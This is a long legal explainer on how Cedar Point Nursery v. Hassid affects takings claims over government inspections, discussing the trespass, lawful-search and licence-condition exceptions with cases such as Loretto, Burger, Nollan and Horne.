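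Breyer's last concern was that it would be impractical to compensate every owner for every brief use of their land. He listed laws that let officials inspect workplaces, meat, preschools, foster homes, dairies, coastal wetlands and waste sites, in some cases at any time of day or night. Under the old approach, a court would ask whether an inspection law went too far, and most such laws would not. Officials would now need to fit each law into an exception, and he thought the exceptions were vague. One exception applies when owners must accept inspection in return for a government benefit, and he wondered whether electricity and sewage collection would count as benefits.

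Roberts called the fear "unfounded" and wrote that the complexity of modern society only made basic property rights more important. He relied on three exceptions: isolated trespasses, entries that owners never had a right to refuse (such as lawful searches), and access that an owner must grant in return for a benefit such as a licence. Later sections discuss searches and licences. Breyer would also have let California avoid an injunction by compensating the growers, a point the majority did not address.

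### Did the Court overrule part of *Loretto*?

Roberts wrote that the Court had already held that a physical appropriation "is a taking whether it is permanent or temporary". Some scholars think he was changing the law without admitting it. Wolf (*Cornerstones and Keystones*, *University of Illinois Law Review*, 2026) calls this "stealth overruling", where a court deprives an earlier decision of its force without openly overruling it. He names *Cedar Point* as one of six examples in recent takings law. Duncan Hosie described such reversals more generally in 2025, though Wolf notes that none of Hosie's examples concerned takings.

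Wolf points out that the word "permanent" or "permanently" appears at least 29 times in the *Loretto* majority opinion. He also notes that three of the decisions Roberts cited for the claim that duration does not matter were condemnation cases, in which the government had formally acquired property. *Causby* involved a physical invasion, but Wolf considers low-flying military aircraft very different from organisers visiting a farm "a few days a year". That phrase understates the burden on the growers, since the regulation allowed visits on 120 days a year.

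Wolf argues that the Supreme Court should have explained why it changed its mind, using the factors it applied in 2022 when it overruled its abortion precedents, such as the quality of the earlier reasoning and how far people had relied on it. The Court had openly done something similar in a 2019 takings case, *Knick v. Township of Scott*. Wolf does not claim that the Court lacked the power to change its mind, and he accepts that the justices might still have reached the same result.

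An article from the Hoover Institution defends the majority. It argues that "permanent" in *Loretto* could never have been literal, because a cable box wears out and it would be odd to deny the landlord compensation for that reason. On this view, Roberts exploited a gap that already existed. The Federal Circuit had similarly said in *Hendler*, the monitoring-well case, that "permanent" does not mean forever. But the argument works better for objects than for visits, because a box that lasts ten years shuts the owner out of its space for all that time, while an organiser leaves after an hour.

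Supporters and critics of *Cedar Point* largely agree about its effect. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, welcomed the decision on the day it came out and said that even a temporary invasion now requires compensation if the government authorises it. Another post there complained that the Court had eliminated *Loretto*'s line between permanent occupations and temporary invasions without replacing it. That complaint goes a little too far, since the majority did distinguish access rights from trespasses, but duration no longer matters in the way it did in *Loretto*.

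*Loretto*'s holding that a permanent physical occupation is a per se taking still stands. The Court did not need its remarks about temporary access to decide a case about a cable, so one could dismiss them as an aside. Wolf answers that other courts have since relied on those remarks to decide cases, so abandoning them also unsettles those decisions.

Two of his examples suggest that *Cedar Point* weakens some earlier rulings more than others. In 1996, a Wisconsin court found no taking when a city's sewage twice flooded a woman's basement and then receded. That result could probably stand today, because nobody had given the city a right to flood her house. In 2006, South Dakota's highest court found no per se taking in a law that let hunters on public roads shoot certain game in flight over private land. That ruling is harder to defend after *Cedar Point*, because the state had given the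 hunters a continuing permission that the landowners could not refuse.

### When does trespass become an access right?

Under the exception for trespass, the U.S. Supreme Court majority left isolated physical invasions to ordinary trespass law if they do not rest on a granted right of access. For example, an official who enters the wrong building by mistake has invaded somebody's property, but the government has not gained a right to send the official back.

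Repeated visits can show that the government is claiming such a right even if no law grants one. Roberts relied on *Portsmouth Harbor Land & Hotel Co. v. United States* (1922), a dispute over coastal defence guns that the government fired across private land. In that case, the Court said that a single act might not be enough, but that "[e]very successive trespass adds to the force of the evidence". If the firing continues for long enough, a court can infer that the government means to fire across the land whenever it likes.

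The majority did not say how many entries this exception allows. Breyer tested it with the example of a school bus that stops on private land so the children can picnic. He asked whether the stops would still be isolated if they happened three times a year or once a week, and whether it would matter if the buses came from one school or from every school.

Whether the stops are a taking probably depends first on whether the school district has a legal right to make them. If an ordinance lets its buses use the field, the owner has lost the right to refuse them, and the number of picnics should affect only the compensation. If there is no ordinance, a court would have to look at the pattern of stops. A few stops in different years look like trespasses, but a stop every Tuesday for two years suggests that the district thinks it is entitled to be there. Breyer's complaint about uncertainty is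 fair for the many cases that would fall between these two.

The Court treats flooding somewhat differently. In *Arkansas Game and Fish Commission v. United States* (2012), it told judges to consider how long a temporary flood lasted, whether the government intended or could have foreseen it, and what kind of land it covered. Breyer took this as evidence that courts should balance such factors for temporary invasions in general. Roberts replied that floods raise difficult questions about causation and that the case merely applied the distinction between trespasses and takings to flooding. His explanation is plausible, and it suggests that these factors will be less useful for inspections, because an agency clearly causes its inspector's visit.

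The trespass exception will seldom protect an ordinary inspection programme. Inspection laws usually give officials a right to return at any reasonable time, and the more clearly a law authorises the visits, the harder it is for the government to call them isolated trespasses. The exception is more useful for a one-off entry, like the single two-hour visit to the solvent plant.

### The owl surveys

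An order that lets officials come and go for a limited period is harder to classify. In 1998, a federal court gave the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service five months to look for owls on land owned by Boise Cascade, a timber company. A pair of northern spotted owls, a threatened species, had nested in the company's 65 acres of old-growth forest in Clatsop County, Oregon. The female died and the male moved away, so the state lifted its restriction on logging. The Service still thought logging might harm other owls that could nest there.

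Boise Cascade sued for a declaration that it could log, and the government asked the court to stop it. The court temporarily banned logging and let officials survey the forest from April to August. They found a young owl living there, and the court then barred logging unless the company obtained a permit. After that owl died too, the Service said no permit was needed, and the court lifted the ban in August 1999. The company then claimed $295,012 from the government, arguing among other things that the surveys were a per se taking under *Loretto*. It also argued that the owls' presence was a physical occupation, but that argument failed because the government had not put the owls there.

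In *Boise Cascade Corporation v. United States* (2002), the Federal Circuit also rejected the argument about the surveys. Judge Clevenger wrote that *Loretto* covered only permanent and exclusive occupations. The surveyors had made brief visits, left nothing behind and not shut the company out of its forest. He compared their lawful entry to "a temporary trespass" and contrasted it with the wells in *Hendler*, which had stayed in the ground for years.

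This reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Cedar Point*. The majority held that the duration of a right to enter affects only the amount of compensation, so a five-month right can still be a taking. The trespass exception does not apply either, because it covers people without a granted right of access, and the surveyors had a court order. Wolf writes that the ruling may no longer be valid after *Cedar Point*. Breyer listed the owl surveys among ordinary entries on private land, but the majority did not discuss them.

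Clevenger anticipated part of the later argument. Roberts supported his point about duration with decisions from the 1940s in which the government had taken over the rest of a lease. Clevenger had discussed two of the same decisions and explained that in each the government had occupied the whole property, though only temporarily. These decisions show that temporary possession can be a taking, but they are weaker support for treating visits as takings when the owner stays in possession.

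The result in *Boise Cascade* may survive on a narrower ground. Clevenger also relied on the surveys' purpose, which was to gather information a court needed to decide a case the company had started. A judge today could reason that landowners have no right to refuse a court-ordered inspection of land at issue in their own lawsuit, so the order took nothing from the company. If the Service surveyed the same forest for five months under a regulation, with no lawsuit or court order, it could not use that argument. The Service would have to show that the surveys were lawful searches or that the company had to accept them in return for a permit.

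## Are lawful government searches exempt?

For inspectors, the most important exception to *Cedar Point*'s per se rule is probably the one for lawful searches. The U.S. Supreme Court majority described it as covering "government searches that are consistent with the Fourth Amendment and state law".

A court must therefore decide whether an inspection was lawful before applying this exception. The Supreme Court's Fourth Amendment rules on administrative searches now help decide takings cases too.

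### Limits that come with the title

Lawful searches are one kind of background restriction, a limit that property law had already placed on an owner's title. The government takes nothing by enforcing such a limit, because the owner never had the right in question. For example, the government does not have to pay compensation when it orders a landowner to stop a nuisance, an activity that seriously harms the neighbours or the public.

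Deciding what counts as a nuisance is harder. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court gave two examples of what a state could forbid on this ground: filling in a lakebed so that other people's land floods, and keeping a nuclear power plant on an earthquake fault. Davidson and Mulvaney, in *Per Se Non-Takings* (2025), doubt that either was traditionally a nuisance. If they are right, background restrictions are less fixed than the name suggests.

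Nuisance law would let the state order the solvent company to stop its vapour drifting into nearby houses, but it does not explain why an inspector may enter a plant that shows no sign of a leak.

The common law also let people enter private property in an emergency, for example to avert an imminent public disaster or serious harm to a person. Courts have applied the same idea to destroying property. In 1880, the Supreme Court held that Boston did not have to pay for a building it had demolished to stop a fire from spreading. An explosion at the solvent plant would let officials enter without a warrant, but it would not justify monthly visits for the following year.

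Two federal appeals courts have recently used these old privileges in cases about police damage. According to Davidson and Mulvaney, the Fifth Circuit refused in 2023 to exempt everything the government does under its police power, but it excused a destructive raid on a home as a necessity. In *Slaybaugh v. Rutherford County* (2024), police fired 35 cans of tear gas into a house to arrest a murder suspect, causing about $70,000 of damage. The Sixth Circuit denied the owner compensation under what it called a "search-and-arrest privilege". *Slaybaugh* is closer to an inspection case than the Fifth Circuit case is, because the court relied on the officers' authority to make a lawful arrest.

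Justice Breyer, dissenting in *Cedar Point*, asked whether courts should recognise only the privileges that existed in, say, 1789, or bring some up to date, perhaps with a necessity exception for preserving animal habitats. The majority did not answer directly. But it cited decisions from both 1816 and 1967 to support its point about searches, so it probably did not mean to limit the exception for searches to those familiar to the founders.

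### Warrants for inspections

In 1967, the Supreme Court decided *Camara v. Municipal Court*, about a home, and *See v. City of Seattle*, about a commercial warehouse. In both cases, it held that officials enforcing building and safety codes generally need a warrant, a judge's written permission to search, if the occupant refuses to let them in.

An inspection warrant is easier to obtain than a warrant in a criminal case. Police looking for evidence of a crime must normally give a judge good reason to believe that the evidence is in a particular place. Under *Camara*, an inspector can get a warrant without suspecting the owner of anything, by showing that the agency has reasonable standards for choosing which buildings to inspect and that this building meets them. The standards can depend on the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the area.

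The warrant still protects the owner. A judge has confirmed that the inspector has legal authority and that the inspector did not single out the business over a private grudge. The warrant also limits where the inspector may look.

In *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a Los Angeles law that required hotels to record their guests' details, keep them for 90 days and show them to any police officer on request. An operator who refused could face six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck down the duty to show the records, by five votes to four, because operators had no opportunity for precompliance review, in which a neutral decision-maker considers the demand before the operator faces a penalty for refusing it.

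The majority did not think this would burden the police much. A review is necessary only if the operator objects, and officers can issue an administrative subpoena, a formal demand for records, on the spot without suspecting a violation. The Court left in place the duty to keep the records.

The appeals court in *Patel* used language close to that of takings law. It held that the inspections were searches because the records were the hotel's private property, so the hotel had a right to exclude others from prying into them. Chief Justice Roberts, who later made the right to exclude central to *Cedar Point*, was one of the four dissenters when the Supreme Court decided *Patel*.

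### Closely regulated industries

Officials can inspect some businesses without a warrant even if the owner objects. The leading decision is the Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987). Joseph Burger took cars apart and sold the parts at a junkyard in Brooklyn. In November 1982, five plainclothes police officers came to inspect it under a state law. Burger had neither the licence nor the record of vehicles that the law required. The officers copied identification numbers from cars and parts in the yard, found that some of the items were stolen and arrested him.

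The Court upheld the inspection 6–3. It reasoned that owners in a "closely regulated" industry can expect less privacy than other businesses, so a warrantless inspection is reasonable if it meets three conditions:

- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Warrantless inspections are necessary to make the regulation work.
- The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must tell owners that inspections will happen and who may carry them out, and limit their time, place and scope.

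New York had begun regulating vehicle dismantlers only fairly recently. The Supreme Court majority still considered Burger's business closely regulated, because it saw dismantling as a new branch of the junk and second-hand trade, which the state had regulated for many years. Justice Brennan replied in dissent that the business was not closely regulated "unless most New York City businesses are".

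In *Patel*, the Supreme Court took a narrower view. It had recognised only four closely regulated industries, which the Washington Legal Foundation (2015) lists as liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Hotels did not pose a comparable risk to the public, and most of the rules they followed also applied to many other businesses. Rory Little wrote on SCOTUSblog that the decision appeared to limit the category to intrinsically dangerous industries, though he found junkyards an odd fit.

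Open Casebook reports that several federal appeals courts have extended the category beyond the four industries to food and drug inspections. Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, complains in *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment* that courts have repeatedly stretched the category, which is consistent with those decisions. But in the ruling the foundation was celebrating, the court found the cannabis inspections unconstitutional because the scheme gave officers too much discretion.

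A Kansas dog kennel case shows how a court might treat an industry that is not on the list. State law made unannounced, warrantless inspections a condition of a kennel licence. The Tenth Circuit (2024) sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether kennels were closely regulated and, if so, whether the inspections were reasonable. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, the trial court found 34 years of regulation insufficient and noted that only nine other states had similar inspections.

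The takings exception requires a search to comply with state law as well as the Fourth Amendment, so satisfying *Burger* is not always enough. In New York, where *Burger* arose, the state's highest court rejected the closely regulated exception under the state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992). A warrantless inspection there could be lawful under the Fourth Amendment and still fall outside the takings exception.

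### One inspection, with and without a warrant

Suppose a state law lets inspectors enter any solvent plant once a year to measure the vapour, and the company from the earlier example refuses to let them in.

In the first version, the inspector goes to a judge. She has no evidence that the company is breaking the law, but she shows that the statute covers the plant, that her agency visits plants in rotation and that nobody has inspected this one for fourteen months. The judge issues a warrant for the room with the vats, during working hours. The inspector returns, takes readings for two hours and leaves.

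The search is reasonable under *Camara*, and we can assume it complies with state law. The company had no right to refuse this entry, so the state has taken no property and owes no compensation. Repeated trespasses can become a taking, but there is still no taking if the inspector returns every year with a new warrant, because each visit is a lawful search.

In the second version, the inspector has no warrant and there is no emergency. She tells the company that the statute entitles her to enter immediately and that the company will be fined if it refuses, so it lets her in under protest. A court would have to decide whether making solvents is a closely regulated industry. The state could argue that it is because of the risk of fire and poisoning, but it is not among the Supreme Court's four examples. If the court agrees with the state and the statute meets the conditions in *Burger*, the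 result is the same as with a warrant.

If the court rejects the argument, the search was unlawful because the company could not have the demand reviewed before facing a fine. The state can then no longer rely on the search exception, but the inspection is not automatically a taking. If the inspector had misunderstood her powers, a single visit might be only a trespass. But this statute gives inspectors a continuing right to enter without a warrant, which looks like the access rights that *Cedar Point* treats as per se takings. The state would then have to argue that the company had accepted inspections as a condition of a licence.

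Even so, the company would probably gain more from its Fourth Amendment claim. A court that finds the warrantless entries unconstitutional can forbid them, ending any continuing right of access that the state would have to pay for. A takings award might cover only the past visit, which lasted two hours. The state could avoid most of the risk by telling inspectors to get a warrant whenever an owner objects.

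Perhaps for this reason, courts in recent inspection cases have said little about the limits of the takings exception. In the Sixth Circuit's *Herschfus v. City of Oak Park, Mich* (2025), a landlord challenged a city's refusal to license him unless he agreed to an inspection. The court found the demand reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, and his constitutional challenge did not include a takings claim. In *Barstow Proprietor Association v. City of Barstow*, an unpublished 2024 decision, the Ninth Circuit dismissed both Fourth Amendment and takings claims without needing the exception, because the owners had not plausibly alleged that an official entered their property or that any physical invasion occurred.

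### Does the exception cover equipment left behind?

The majority in *Cedar Point* wrote about excluding "an official engaged in a reasonable search" and about privileges "to access private property". Both phrases describe people entering property, and the majority did not say whether an official may leave a sensor on the wall.

An owner would argue that the strict rule in *Loretto* still applies to the sensor, even if the visit to install it was lawful. The older monitoring cases support this argument, since the government was liable for the wells in *Hendler* and the sensors in *Otay Mesa* even though both agencies were carrying out federal law. But both cases predate *Cedar Point*, so neither court considered the search exception in its present form.

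The government could reply that the exception covers searches, and that a lawful search can involve much more than walking through a building. In *Johnson v. Manitowoc County* (2011), police with search warrants cut up a couch and jackhammered through a garage floor, and the Seventh Circuit found no taking. If the garage owner had no claim for a ruined floor, it seems strange to compensate a company for a small sensor that a judge has approved.

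But the search in *Johnson* ended, and the owner got the whole garage back, though it was damaged. A company can't use the part of its wall that a sensor occupies until the sensor is removed. The exception should cover a meter that an inspector puts down during a visit, and perhaps an air sampler that she leaves running for a few days under a warrant. The exception is much harder to apply to a sensor with no removal date, because a warrant for a particular search does not normally give the government an indefinite right to occupy the premises.

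The answer may also depend on why searches are exempt. Davidson and Mulvaney divide government actions that are never takings into two groups. In the first, the owner never had the right at issue. In the second, the owner had the right, but courts refuse compensation because of an overriding public interest or another legal concern. They put law enforcement in the second group, while the *Cedar Point* majority put reasonable searches in the first. Davidson and Mulvaney accept that one could describe all their examples as background restrictions.

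If the exception is based on what owners traditionally had no right to refuse, the government would need to show that officials could traditionally leave equipment behind. If it is based on the public interest, an agency could argue that a sensor protects people better than an annual visit. That argument would be hard to reconcile with *Loretto*, where the Court found a taking regardless of the public benefit. Davidson and Mulvaney observe that courts rarely explain in detail why law enforcement is exempt, which leaves later judges little reasoning to apply to a new kind of device.

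They argue more broadly that strict rules in takings law do not always favour owners and often depend on conditions that require judgment. The search exception is an example. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the right to exclude "cannot be balanced away", but a judge deciding whether an inspection is reasonable has to weigh the public's need for it against the intrusion.

### From regular visits to constant observation

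A state might argue that a long history of inspections also justifies watching a business constantly. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), quoted in Open Casebook, the Supreme Court reasoned that a gun dealer who accepts a federal licence knows that officials will inspect the business. If officials may already visit on any working day without a warrant, a camera in the room they inspect might reveal little more than they could see in person, and it would interrupt work less.

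This argument is hard to reconcile with *Burger*, which requires limits on an inspection's time, place and scope, because constant observation has no time limit. It is also circular, as Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) suggests about the closely regulated doctrine in general. If past regulation reduces the privacy a business can expect, each new form of oversight makes the next one easier to justify.

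The Supreme Court has said that a statute can become a background restriction, but it has not said when. Davidson and Mulvaney suggest that the majority in *Cedar Point* may have been influenced by how unusual California's access rule was. If so, a monitoring law that only one or two states have adopted would be unlikely to qualify as a background restriction.

The Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* (2026), a brief in a vessel-tracking case, argues that courts should give less weight to privacy expectations and also test warrantless administrative searches against the Fourth Amendment's protection from government trespass. If the Supreme Court agreed, a history of close regulation might no longer be enough to justify officials attaching a device to private property, because that history mainly shows that the owner could expect little privacy.

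The Ninth Circuit recently considered constant recording in gun shops but did not have to decide whether past inspections justified it. California requires dealers to install the surveillance equipment themselves. The dealers' lawyers argued in Michel & Associates' *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025) that this requirement physically invaded the dealers' property. According to LAW.co's *Richards v. Newsom* (2026), the court found no search because the dealers had not alleged that the government had physically intruded or accessed the recordings. It also rejected their takings claim, partly because the government did not take possession of any property. A court would have to consider the search exception more closely if the state put its own cameras in the shops and officials watched the footage.

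## Can access be made a condition of a licence?

It can, within limits. The U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Cedar Point* wrote that the government may require an owner to grant access in return for a benefit such as a permit, licence or registration. The condition must relate to the effects of what the owner wants to do and be roughly proportionate to them (the "nexus and proportionality" test). An access right that meets this test is not a taking, even if inspectors can keep returning for as long as the licence lasts.

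Chief Justice Roberts cited four federal laws, on pesticides, hydroelectric projects, pharmaceuticals and nuclear materials, as examples of inspections that should pass this test easily. *Brief for the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, which the business federation filed in support of the growers, describes how several of these laws work. The Environmental Protection Agency registers pesticides and may enter places where they are held for sale to inspect and sample them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects power plants to check that they comply with the rules for keeping their licences.

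A licence condition is a defence only to the takings claim. The Kansas kennel law described earlier made inspections a condition of a licence, but the courts still tested them under the Fourth Amendment.

### Four disputes over building permits

The test comes from disputes about land. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), James Nollan wanted to rebuild his beachfront house. The commission would allow it only if he let the public walk across his property along the shore. The commission argued that the new house would add to a "wall" of buildings that kept people from realising there was a beach behind it.

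The Supreme Court assumed that protecting the view was a legitimate aim and that the commission could have refused the permit on that ground. If so, the commission could also have granted the permit on a condition that protected the view, such as a viewing spot on Nollan's land. But a path along the sand did nothing for people looking towards the ocean from the road. Because the demand lacked a connection to the aim of protecting the view, the Court called it "an out-and-out plan of extortion" (Hodges and La Fetra, 2025, *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado*). *Nollan* therefore established the nexus requirement. A state that could refuse a permit to prevent a harm may instead attach a condition that addresses the same harm, but it may not use the permit to obtain something else for free.

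*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a proportionality requirement. Florence Dolan wanted to expand her plumbing and electrical supply store, and the city demanded about a tenth of her land for a stream buffer and a bicycle path. The Court accepted that both demands were connected to the project, since a larger store could worsen flooding and traffic. But it required the city to make "some sort of individualized determination" that the demands matched the project's impact in nature and extent. The city had studies showing that such measures help in general, but the Court did not think these were enough.

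In *Dolan*, the city wanted the land beside the stream left unbuilt and also opened to the public. Leaving it unbuilt would reduce flooding, but the Court could not see how letting people walk across it would help. The demand for public access would have taken away Dolan's right to exclude others without serving the purpose the city had given for it.

In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida landowner wanted to develop 3.7 acres of a 14.9-acre site. The water district said he could either build on less of the land and place a conservation easement over 13.9 acres, or pay for work on district land several miles away. He refused both, and the district denied the permit. The Court held that the nexus and proportionality test applies to demands for money and to permits denied because the applicant rejected a condition. An agency therefore cannot avoid the test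 by turning away companies that refuse to admit inspectors. The Court said its decision did not affect taxes and user fees, so an ordinary charge for an inspector's time probably falls outside the test.

In *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a fee that a legislature had set in advance. George Sheetz wanted to put a manufactured house on his land in rural California, and the county charged him $23,420 towards road improvements. The county took the amount from a schedule based on the type and location of development, without assessing how much traffic his house would cause. According to Hodges and La Fetra, a church of more than 34,000 square feet would have paid the same amount, though Hodges was on Sheetz's legal team. California's courts had exempted fees set by legislation from the test. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that exemption, which the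 county no longer defended.

Most inspection conditions also come from legislation, so after *Sheetz* legislatures cannot assume they are exempt. But the Court left open whether a condition for a whole class of properties must be tailored as closely as one aimed at a single project. If it must, an agency might have to justify its inspections plant by plant. Roberts's comment in *Cedar Point* that the test "should not be difficult to satisfy" suggests the Court would not demand this for ordinary safety inspections.

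### Two conditions for the solvent plant

Suppose the state licenses solvent plants because the vapour can poison workers or explode. To hold a licence, a plant must let inspectors into the rooms with the vats and storage tanks up to four times a year, during working hours, and again after any reported leak.

This condition should pass, so the company probably has no takings claim, even though it has lost its power to refuse these visits. The inspectors measure a danger that the company creates by making solvents. The state could refuse to license a plant whose vapour it had no way to check, so under *Nollan* it may grant the licence on condition that it can check. The burden is also modest, because the inspectors may enter only the rooms where the danger arises and will be there for a few hours a year.

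Suppose the licence also requires the company to open every property it owns in the state, at any hour, so that officials can look for violations of any law. One is a warehouse twenty miles away that holds only cardboard boxes.

This condition should fail for the warehouse, because making solvents creates no danger there. The state is unlikely to persuade a court by arguing that a company which cheats on its taxes is also likely to be careless with chemicals, because that argument would justify searching anything owned by any licensed business. Even at the plant, a right to enter the payroll office at midnight seems out of proportion to the need to measure vapour. The state could solve the problem by limiting the condition to places where the company makes or stores solvents. If it had a good reason to inspect the warehouse, it could seek a warrant and rely on the exception for lawful searches.

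At the oral argument in *Cedar Point Nursery, et al. v. Victoria Hassid, et al* (U.S. Supreme Court transcript, 2021), Justice Thomas raised a more extreme case, asking whether California could make farms available to the state police for training outside business hours. California's lawyer thought the owner would have a stronger takings claim than the growers had, partly because the training would have nothing to do with the business on the land. The lawyer was applying the *Penn Central* test, but the lack of connection to the business would also make it hard to show a nexus if the state made such access a condition of a licence.

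### The Hornes' raisins

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) limits what the government can demand from people who want to sell ordinary goods. Marvin and Laura Horne, California raisin producers, objected to the reserve described earlier, which a federal marketing order set up to support prices. ELR's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) traces the order to a 1937 law and notes that producers who did not comply faced penalties.

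A committee set up under the order decided how large the reserve should be and what to do with it. It could sell the raisins outside the ordinary domestic market or give them away. Growers were entitled to any proceeds left after export subsidies and the committee's expenses. The reserve was 47 per cent of the crop in the first of the two years at issue and 30 per cent in the second. The growers' share of the proceeds was less than their production costs in the first year and nothing in the second.

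The Hornes refused to hand over their raisins and turned away the government's trucks. The government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, and added a penalty of just over $200,000.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the raisin reserve. It reasoned that the Constitution protects personal property, such as raisins, less than land, and it compared the reserve to a permit condition that met the nexus and proportionality requirements. The Supreme Court reversed. Roberts wrote, as quoted in Agri-Pulse's *Supreme Court rules for raisin farmer* (2015), that the government must pay when it takes a car, just as it must when it takes a home. A regulator who takes a company's equipment or samples therefore cannot avoid the per se rule by arguing that they are not land.

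The government had still taken the growers' property even though they kept a right to any net proceeds. That money counts towards compensation, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). The vote on the taking was 8–1, although three of the eight wanted a lower court to reconsider the remedy (Morrison, *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, 2015). The other five held that compensation could be measured by the government's own figure for the fine, according to Justia's *Horne v. Dep't of Agriculture* (2015).

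The government also argued that the Hornes had accepted the reserve by choosing to sell raisins, since they could have planted other crops or sold their grapes for wine. A New York Times report quotes Roberts's reply that "Let them sell wine" was probably not much comfort to the growers. The argument resembles the one that failed in *Loretto*, where the cable company said the landlord could stop renting out apartments.

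The government also relied on *Monsanto*, where the Court had allowed some disclosure of a pesticide maker's data as a condition of registration. Roberts thought a permit to sell hazardous chemicals was very different from permission to sell raisins. He wrote that selling produce in interstate commerce is "not a special governmental benefit" that the government may "hold hostage" until the owner gives up a constitutional right (quoted in Pacific Legal Foundation's *The right to use your property isn't a privilege*).

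*Horne* does not rule out inspections of raisin growers. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that selling produce is subject to reasonable regulation. The reserve requirement took raisins from growers to support raisin prices, whereas an inspector who checks raisins for mould protects consumers and leaves the crop with the grower.

### When is permission to do business a benefit?

*Horne* can be read to mean that the government can attach an access condition only to a special privilege. A permit to sell pesticides would qualify, but a licence to run a bakery might not, because baking bread is as ordinary as growing raisins.

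*Nollan* makes this reading difficult. The Court wrote that the right to build on one's own land is not a governmental benefit, but it would still have upheld a permit condition that protected the view. An ordinary right of ownership can therefore be subject to permit conditions. The better question may be whether the state could refuse permission to prevent a harm, and whether the condition addresses the same harm. The bakery's owner has a right to sell bread, but not contaminated bread, so the state can make kitchen inspections a condition of the licence.

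But this approach does not fully explain *Horne* either. The Court accepted that a mere limit on sales might not have been a per se taking. If a power to forbid sales always included a power to attach conditions with the same purpose, the government could have taken the raisins to support prices. The Ninth Circuit had reasoned similarly, and the Supreme Court rejected its conclusion without working through nexus and proportionality. Perhaps the difference is that a valid condition reduces a danger from the owner's activity, while the reserve made growers supply goods to a public programme. This distinction is not perfectly clear, since oversupply is also an effect of selling raisins, but it explains why a safety inspection is much easier to defend than the reserve.

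A second difficulty is how little the government has to give in return. Roberts listed "registration" beside permits and licences, and registering may involve nothing more than filing a form. The exception might also reach further than one of his examples suggests. He described the federal law as covering pharmaceutical inspections, but the Chamber notes in its brief that the law also covers factories that make food and cosmetics. If registration alone is enough, a legislature could require every business to register and make inspections a condition of registering. Nexus and proportionality would still limit the inspections, but it would be odd to call the registration a benefit. The same problem could arise with a law that licensed AI developers or put conditions on chip exports.

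Smith suggests in *Inspections, Exceptions, and Expectations* that owners with minor permits could exploit this uncertainty. His examples include a farmer with a general permit to discharge a little waste into a wetland, and the owner of a Christmas tree farm who would not expect inspections. They could argue that their permits are worth much less than a pesticide registration, or that their work is not a matter of public concern. The value of the permit should not decide the case, because the Court's test compares the condition with the effects of the activity. But proportionality still helps these owners, because a business that creates few dangers justifies less inspection. On a Christmas tree farm, a yearly check for plant disease would be much easier to justify than a daily visit.

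### Inspections without a licence

The Chamber filed its *Cedar Point* brief partly to reassure the Court that a ruling for the growers would not end safety inspections. It argued that many inspections, including those of drugs, meat, pesticides and power plants, are valid licence conditions because they are "germane", or relevant, to the licence's purpose. It defended others, including those under the federal workplace safety law, by relying on the government's power to conduct reasonable searches. Some, such as inspections of licensed gun dealers, would qualify on both grounds.

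At the oral argument, Roberts read a sentence from this brief to the growers' lawyer, Joshua Thompson, and asked whether he agreed. Thompson preferred to rely on the search power, whether or not the inspections benefited the owners. He gave the same answer when Justice Breyer mentioned a law requiring officials to inspect certain coal mines at least four times a year. On licence conditions, he said that selling strawberry plants is not a government benefit that the state can hold for ransom.

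The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had argued something similar in the raisin case. Its *Horne v. Department of Agriculture II* (2015) describes a brief urging the Court not to let regulators make interstate trade conditional on giving up property rights. In *Cedar Point*, however, the Chamber called meat inspection a suitable condition on entering the market. The two positions are compatible if the purpose of the condition matters, because inspectors check whether meat is safe and the raisin reserve had nothing to do with safety. But the Chamber could no longer say that trade in ordinary food can never carry an access condition.

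In his dissent, Breyer challenged the exception by asking whether the right to sell meat labelled "inspected" across state lines was one of the "certain benefits" the majority had in mind, and he pointed to *Horne* as a reason to doubt it. Some of the inspection laws he listed do not depend on a licence, such as the one on workplace safety, since a business like an accounting firm does not need a federal safety licence to hire staff.

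Smith develops this problem using two environmental laws, Superfund and the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act. Both let officials enter places with hazardous substances or waste, even if the owner has never applied for a permit. He argues that owners could call these inspections per se takings because the owners receive no particular benefit in return.

However, the owners would also have to show that the exception for lawful searches does not apply. Smith thinks this exception does not cover regulatory inspections because they do not require a warrant. That seems mistaken, because a search without a warrant can still be lawful, as in closely regulated industries. The gap in the exceptions is therefore probably narrower than Smith suggests. It is most serious for visits that are neither government searches nor licence conditions, for example if a law let a private organisation enter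 a factory to do research.

*Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery* (2022) reads *Cedar Point* more broadly, as allowing the government to require access to avoid a risk to the public as well as in return for a benefit. Roberts's opinion gives this reading some support. He distinguished the union visits from safety inspections because the visits were not relevant to "any benefit provided to agricultural employers or any risk posed to the public". If public risk is enough by itself, the government can require workplace inspections without making them a condition of a licence. But when Roberts set out the exception, he referred only to conditions on receiving benefits, so a legislature would take less risk by attaching the inspection to a licence.

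### Inspectors who stay

Some industries must give inspectors somewhere to work or sleep. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Its rule 10 CFR 50.70 has long required plants to provide, on request, rent-free office space for the inspectors' exclusive use. The plant must also supply heating, lighting and cleaning. The guideline for a site with one reactor is 250 square feet. Resident inspectors can move around the plant much like regular employees, and workers must not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

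Slaughterhouses have a similar duty towards inspectors from the Department of Agriculture. Under 9 CFR 307.1, they must provide a rent-free furnished office and launder the inspectors' outer work clothes. Small plants that do not need a full-time inspector may be excused if there are suitable facilities nearby.

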